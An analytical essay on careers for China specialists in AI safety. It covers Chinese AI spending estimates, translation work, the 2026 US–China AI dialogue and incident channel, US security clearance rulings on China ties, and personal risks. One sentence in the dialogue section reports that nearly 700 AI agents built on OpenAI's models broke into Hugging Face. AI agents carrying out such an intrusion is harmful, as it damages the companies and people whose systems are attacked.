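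The charity's list of leading Western labs needs updating. It includes Google Brain, which Google merged into Google DeepMind in 2023, and leaves out Anthropic. The charity also suggests advising the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which delivered its final report in 2019.

### What the work produces

A study of Chinese government spending shows what a specialist can add. In the late 2010s, some Americans believed that Beijing was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. This mattered because a government that thinks a rival is far outspending it has a reason to hurry. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of CSET used publicly available sources to estimate the Chinese government's spending on AI research. They concluded that it was probably a few billion dollars in 2018. They had only low to moderate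 confidence in that figure, but were more confident that the total was not in the tens of billions.

Besides being fluent in Chinese, an analyst doing this kind of work has to know which bodies fund research and which large sums are only planning targets and may never be spent.

80,000 Hours still cites the study, in the present tense, for the claim that the two governments' spending is of the same order of magnitude. That was a fair summary for 2018, but AI has changed a great deal in the eight years since. The study also left out private spending, and companies now pay for most of the development of the strongest models. Knowing how much China spends on AI today would require a new estimate that includes companies.

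Translation is the other example. Because of the imbalance Jeffrey Ding observed, Chinese analysts can follow arguments among Americans, but most Americans see only what Chinese officials choose to publish in English. In response, Ding started *ChinAI* in 2018, a newsletter that translates Chinese articles and reports about AI and comments on them. Much of its value comes from the choice of texts, which introduces English-speaking readers to debates among Chinese researchers, journalists and businesspeople. CSET also translates Chinese documents on AI, and Stanford University's DigiChina project has done similar work.

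Now that AI models translate well, choosing texts and commenting on them is more valuable than translating them. A newsletter that does this is a good side project for a young specialist, who can use it to build a reputation before getting a job. It is a poor way to earn a salary, since 80,000 Hours expects full-time translation jobs in AI safety to be hard to find. Native Mandarin speakers can also help with translations into Chinese, as advisers did with the Chinese editions of two books about advanced AI, *Life 3.0* and *Human Compatible*.

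### The US–China talks of 2026

If governments want this expertise, the demand should be easiest to see in official talks on AI. The United States and China held one round, in Geneva in May 2024, and then none for two years. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would cover best practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors".

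The matter became more urgent in July, when nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chen reported that by September the US wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that American and Chinese companies police themselves and share information. On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the dialogue now existed. Bessent also said the US had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

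Trump and Xi approved both ideas in Washington later that month. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), their governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, to hold the next exchange no later than November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither side accepted any limit on developing AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy write in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

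Even the name of the dialogue needed care. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term AI, while the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue". In most writing on AI safety, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human. A Chinese official who read the American name that way might conclude that the incident channel didn't cover any existing AI system.

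Bessent said before the next summit, held in Shenzhen, that the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November, and Bessent then announced that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The public knows of this agreement mainly from his television interview, in which he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The difference is large, since a drone's choice of target is a military decision but hardly a major action.

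It is unclear whether the November exchange took place separately from the summit. On 24 November, the caption to a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("US–China AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), still described it as scheduled for that month.

#### Evidence that specialists shaped the talks

The best evidence is the role of Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI. According to Chen's source, Mundie became an important go-between and sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals. AI safeguards were also discussed in late August at a "track 1.5" dialogue in Beijing, a format that mixes officials with outside experts. The participants included Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who speaks Mandarin and has studied China for decades.

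This suggests that unofficial channels gave the two governments a way to test ideas before proposing them formally. It is weaker evidence for the value of a career as a China specialist. Mundie brought seniority and contacts from a company with unusually deep ties to Beijing, and serving as prime minister of Australia is not a path a specialist can plan to follow. Dialogues like these also need people to prepare papers, interpret and keep in touch between meetings, and a younger specialist could realistically get those jobs.

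Think tanks' influence is harder to establish. In July MacCarthy and Schonander recommended that the two sides exchange best practices, including methods of testing models before release, and contact each other when something urgent happened. By November Bessent was describing a very similar arrangement. But he had already talked about best practices in May, and that summer's incidents gave both governments an obvious reason to want an alert system. The resemblance shows that the experts were realistic, but it doesn't show that anyone in the Treasury followed their advice.

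#### The case that specialists matter little

A sceptic would argue that the dialogue would have begun without China specialists, because the leaders wanted a friendly summit and AI gave them something to announce. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in the earlier round, according to Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In 2026 the leading figures were Bessent, a finance minister, and He, who oversees economic policy. They discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump credited good relations to his personal rapport with Xi, and talked about farm exports and Iran.

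That is probably right about the decision to talk, but less so about what happens next. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the US sent technical experts to Geneva while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Somebody who knew how Beijing assigns such work might have predicted the mismatch. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns more generally that the leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through.

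Earlier direct lines between the United States and China have worked poorly. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at CISS, told Lim and Kok that the new system would need named contacts, a shared way of classifying incidents and procedures for emergencies. Each of these depends on knowing how the other government works. An American official, for instance, needs to know which Chinese agency would learn of a runaway AI system first, and whether it could answer the phone without permission from above.

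China specialists are therefore more likely to be useful in making the channel work than they were in getting the leaders to agree to it. Many of the US jobs in this work will be in government, where time spent in China can count against an applicant.

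## Security clearances, personal safety and the risk of doing harm

A year or two in China makes an American more useful to the US government but may also make them harder for it to hire. 80,000 Hours warns that a background in China, "possibly even just visiting", could exclude someone from some Western government jobs. It also cites a milder view from Helen Toner of the think tank CSET, who has suggested that a long stay, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make it harder to get a US security clearance (permission to see classified information). As evidence on the other side, the charity mentions the Boren Awards for future federal employees, which favour study in China. The US government funds these awards, so it presumably wouldn't hold that study against recipients later.

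The Boren Awards no longer support that argument. In March 2026, USCET listed them among the federal programmes that stopped funding study in mainland China during the pandemic and haven't resumed.

### How officials decide on a clearance

Nobody can apply for a US security clearance just to find out whether they would get one. Applicants must be US citizens, and a government agency has to sponsor them for a job that requires access to secrets, as Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (2026). A student therefore has to decide whether to pursue expertise in China without knowing how it will affect their chances of getting a clearance.

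Officials who decide on US security clearances apply the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which cover 13 areas of a person's life, from debt to drug use. Of these, foreign influence and foreign preference matter most for China specialists.

| Tie to China | What raises a concern | What can offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Friends and colleagues | Contact that creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation | Contact is casual and infrequent, or happens on US government business |
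| Family, including a spouse's | The same risk, or a shared home with someone who has such ties | Deep and long-standing ties to the United States |
| Money and property | Substantial interests | Small or routine holdings |
| Work | A job with a foreign government or military | US law authorised the job |

The list of concerns includes close ties to people abroad, though not living abroad itself. Anyone who makes good use of two years in Beijing will come home with such ties, to friends, former colleagues and perhaps a partner. Officials also consider whether the country targets Americans to obtain secrets. They weigh all of this together and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so an applicant can be refused a clearance without having done anything wrong.

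Walsh and colleagues write that there is "no country blacklist" and that neither travel nor foreign connections automatically disqualify anyone. They wrote the toolkit for the US government, which wants people to apply, but their account matches the guidelines. The government-wide rules therefore don't support the idea that a visit alone could exclude someone. A visit may still exclude someone from particular posts, because agencies can add their own requirements.

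### What happened to applicants with ties to China

*ISCR Case No. 12-04461* (2016) is the closest match to the career 80,000 Hours describes. It comes from the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which rules on disputed clearances for defence contractors' staff. The applicant was an American-born policy analyst who lived in China from 2003 to 2010, where he taught English, learned Chinese and took a master's degree. The judge granted the clearance even though he had accepted $8,700 in Chinese government scholarships and knew an officer of the People's Liberation Army from university.

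The reasons are less encouraging than the result, because the judge gave weight to the fact that the analyst had not returned to China, or communicated with anyone living there, since 2010. The analyst kept the language and the knowledge but gave up the network that 80,000 Hours wants specialists to build.

He also waited nearly six years, from January 2011 to November 2016, and the government did not state its objections during the first five. He worked for the contractor throughout, but many employers would not keep a job open that long. His wait was probably extreme, since Walsh and colleagues say clearances can take "several months or longer". Still, foreign contacts and extensive travel can lengthen the process, according to the *FAQs* of DCSA, the defence agency that carries out background investigations.

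Family ties in China can matter more to a clearance decision than years of living there. In *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (2026), the applicant had visited China for a month and spoke no Chinese, but his wife had parents, aunts and cousins there. A judge granted him a clearance in December 2025. The government appealed, and the appeal board reversed the decision in February 2026, holding that an applicant with relatives in a hostile country has "a very heavy burden" to meet. To help his case, his wife had cut her calls to her parents from every week or two to about once a month. The board gave this little weight because the relationship had not changed. A China specialist who marries someone with family there would face the same burden.

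Other decisions have gone both ways:

- In *ISCR Case No. 08-06473* (2011), the judge granted a clearance despite business contacts, an old friend and a small bank account in China.
- In *ISCR Case No. 14-00021* (2014), the successful applicant had in-laws in China but had lived in the United States for nearly 30 years.
- In *ISCR Case No. 15-07460* (2017), the judge refused a clearance over connections with both China and Taiwan.
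- In *ISCR Case No. 23-01584* (2025), the judge refused a woman whose parents and sister lived in Taiwan and had a significant business there.

The 2025 refusal is relevant to Americans who choose Taiwan as a safer place to study, though it concerned family and money, not study.

These cases don't show how often applicants succeed, because a case reaches a judge only after the government has objected. The published decisions leave out everyone who got a clearance without a dispute and everyone who gave up. Rosie Levine of USCET told The PIE News that there is no "clear evidence" that experience in China hurts an applicant's chances, which is compatible with Toner's view. Time in China probably makes a clearance slower and less certain, mainly because of the people an applicant meets there.

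80,000 Hours also gives the successful example of Matthew Pottinger, who reported from Beijing for Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* between 1998 and 2005 and became US deputy national security adviser in 2019. But Pottinger had left China 14 years earlier, and he had worked there for Western news organisations, which the charity expects to cause less trouble than employers linked to the Chinese government.

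Anyone who may want a clearance later should keep a record of addresses, employers and close contacts while abroad, because leaving something out of the application can do more damage than the contact itself. They should also close their foreign bank accounts before they return. The analyst in the 2016 case still had two, with less than $50 in them, because he could not close them from the United States.

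### Employers, sanctions and suspicion

Working for some employers can limit people's later options even if they never want a clearance. Huawei, SenseTime, Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of AI are all on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations. The list doesn't forbid anyone to work for them, but 80,000 Hours warns that doing so could make it harder to get a clearance or to join sensitive projects with American partners. The Beijing Academy promotes international cooperation, but the US Commerce Department claims that it sought advanced technology for military purposes.

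Working for a Western think tank also carries a risk, even one without an anti-China reputation. In March 2021 China sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), Europe's leading think tank on the country, in response to European and British sanctions on Chinese officials. China's sanctions barred their targets from travelling to China or doing business there. China lifted its sanctions on members of the European Parliament in April 2025, but the announcement did not cover MERICS. Applicants should ask the institute whether its staff can now visit China, since an analyst who can't will find it hard to keep their knowledge current.

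Chinese nationals in the West face suspicion whatever their employer. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. According to Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* (2023), a later study by researchers at MIT, Princeton and Harvard found that many academic scientists of Chinese heritage had considered leaving the country, and that the atmosphere had stopped some from applying for government grants. 80,000 Hours reports that the law firm Nixon Peabody noticed a sharp increase in investigations of researchers with ties to China in early 2025.

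American policy on Chinese students has also been unstable, which makes a five-year doctorate hard to plan. In 2025 the US government announced that it would "aggressively" revoke their visas, as the broadcaster GPB reported, but by September President Trump was hoping for more Chinese students. Since September 2020, Britain has required security vetting for postgraduates from China and certain other countries who want to study AI.

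The US clearance guidelines forbid discrimination by race or national origin, but the concern about relatives abroad affects immigrants and their children most. In the 2016 case, the government submitted evidence that Chinese intelligence targets people of Chinese descent and people with relatives in China. The judge disregarded it because the applicant belonged to neither group. That reason would not have applied to a Chinese American with the same career. Many of the people who could become specialists fastest, because they already know China, will therefore find it hardest to work in the US government.

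Chinese citizens can also lose opportunities at home by studying abroad. More than six months of foreign study may disqualify them from some public-sector jobs, such as police posts. The American broadcaster KRDO reports that since 2023 several provinces and cities, including Guangdong and Beijing, have barred people with foreign degrees from *Xuandiaosheng*, a scheme that grooms elite graduates for senior government and Communist Party posts. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese graduates of American universities face stricter visa reviews in the United States and longer security screening for jobs in China.

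### Safety in the country

80,000 Hours recommends that people follow their own government's travel advice. In January 2026 the US and UK governments advised against all travel to Russia, and the UK also advised against travel to parts of Saudi Arabia. For mainland China, the US State Department lowered its warning in November 2024 from "reconsider travel" to "exercise increased caution". Travellers should check the current level before they book.

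The State Department warned travellers that the authorities might monitor their hotel rooms and phones, interrogate or detain them, or bar them from leaving the country (an exit ban), according to the judge's summary in the 2016 clearance case. The risk could be higher for people of Chinese heritage and dual nationals.

China widened its anti-espionage law in July 2023 to cover documents and data related to "national security and interests", which could be interpreted broadly. A specialist in AI governance is more exposed to this law than a scholar of classical poetry, because asking about chip supplies or military uses of AI can easily look like intelligence work.

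The best survey evidence on how often researchers run into trouble predates that change. For *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (2020), Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex surveyed more than 500 scholars of China. About 9% said that in the previous ten years the authorities had "taken them for tea", a euphemism for informal questioning. Among those who did archival research, 26% had been denied access, and 5% of researchers reported some difficulty getting a visa. These figures could be too high if people who had run into trouble were more likely to reply, or too low if others had avoided trouble by choosing safer topics.

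More recently, academics and officials told USCET that incidents affecting American students and scholars are "extremely rare", though USCET gives no count. It mentions a small number of exit bans, and says that Chinese intelligence agents have approached American students and, in a few documented cases, recruited them. For most visitors, then, a refused visa or a cancelled interview is much more likely than detention. The Chinese people they talk to may be in greater danger, because they have no other country to go home to if a conversation causes trouble.

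### How well-meant work can do harm

80,000 Hours warns that one person acting alone can easily do damage that affects everyone in the field. The danger grows with the number of people who could act. Suppose ten specialists each think of sending a Chinese official a proposal that would backfire, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it a good idea. If they decide independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one sends it.

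A job at an AI company can also backfire. Someone who joins a Chinese developer to work on safety may help it release better products sooner, which gives its American rivals a reason to hurry. This is hard to avoid, because a model that reliably follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell. The same objection applies to American companies.

Successful coordination can also harm people. 80,000 Hours asks those who help arrange a compromise to consider which harmful uses of AI might result. For example, a shared method for making models obey their operators would be as useful to a police force that monitors dissidents as to a hospital. Openness about research can also make the race closer by helping a country that is behind catch up.

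In its 2018 guide, the charity 80,000 Hours worries most about public campaigning in China. It argues that a first message is hard to take back, and uses its own history as evidence. Many people still think it mainly recommends earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), although it has often said otherwise. The Chinese government is also wary of independent groups that seek change from below, and 80,000 Hours considers being blacklisted a nearly irreversible setback. It therefore prefers a few strong connections with Chinese experts to any broad campaign.

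This advice was about effective altruism, but it probably applies to AI safety too. If Chinese officials came to see AI safety as a foreign campaign to slow China down, Chinese researchers who care about it would have a harder time.

### Whether the safeguards are enough

80,000 Hours recommends that people build knowledge and a good network, consult that network, and avoid acting alone even when they think it is justified. It tells them to ask a company's current staff about its attitude to risk before joining. It also suggests asking whether the same harm, or worse, would happen without them. People whose colleagues are hostile to the other country should try to keep understanding its perspective.

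These safeguards should prevent many careless mistakes, but they work less well against mistakes that a whole group shares. People in a field this small tend to know one another and read the same things, so a proposal that ten Western AI safety researchers have approved may still offend a Chinese official. The network should therefore include someone who grew up in China and someone who doesn't share the group's views on AI.

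Asking whether the harm would happen anyway is also a weak protection, because almost anyone can answer in their own favour. Before joining a company, a researcher can set a firmer limit by deciding what would make them leave, such as a move to military work, and telling a friend outside the company.

Consultation also has drawbacks. If everybody waits for general agreement, the most cautious member of the group can block a good idea. Discussing a Chinese contact widely may also put them at risk. It makes sense to consult most widely about steps that are hard to undo, such as a public campaign, and to leave people freer to hold a private meeting or write a research paper.

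### How the order of steps changes the risk

A 22-year-old American who wants to work on AI policy in the State Department might study in China first and apply at 25, with many recent friendships there for investigators to examine. If she then waited as long as the 2016 analyst did, she would be almost 31 before she could see a classified document.

If she joins the government first, her background will contain little that would slow the investigation. The department can then teach her Mandarin on full pay and post her to Beijing, where the contacts she makes on official business count in her favour. But she may not get the job or the posting, and a diplomat probably sees less of ordinary Chinese life than a student does. Resigning later to study in China on her own would bring back much of the original risk, since officials would consider her new contacts the next time she needed access.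 If she would be just as happy at a think tank, where few jobs need a clearance, she should go to China early.

A 22-year-old computer science graduate in Beijing who wants to do research on AI safety would gain training and foreign colleagues from a doctorate abroad. A foreign degree would close some posts to him, but a research career rarely depends on them. If he might want to become an official, he should try for *Xuandiaosheng* with his Chinese degree before he studies abroad. He should also be careful about taking a first job at Huawei or the Beijing Academy of AI, because both are on the Entity List, which could put off American partners later. At a university laboratory that is not on the list, he could publish with foreign co-authors first and go abroad afterwards.

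The American can recover more easily from doing things in the wrong order, because her contacts in China will fade if she lets them, as the analyst's did. She would mainly lose time. He will always have a foreign degree, so he can recover only if the rules change.
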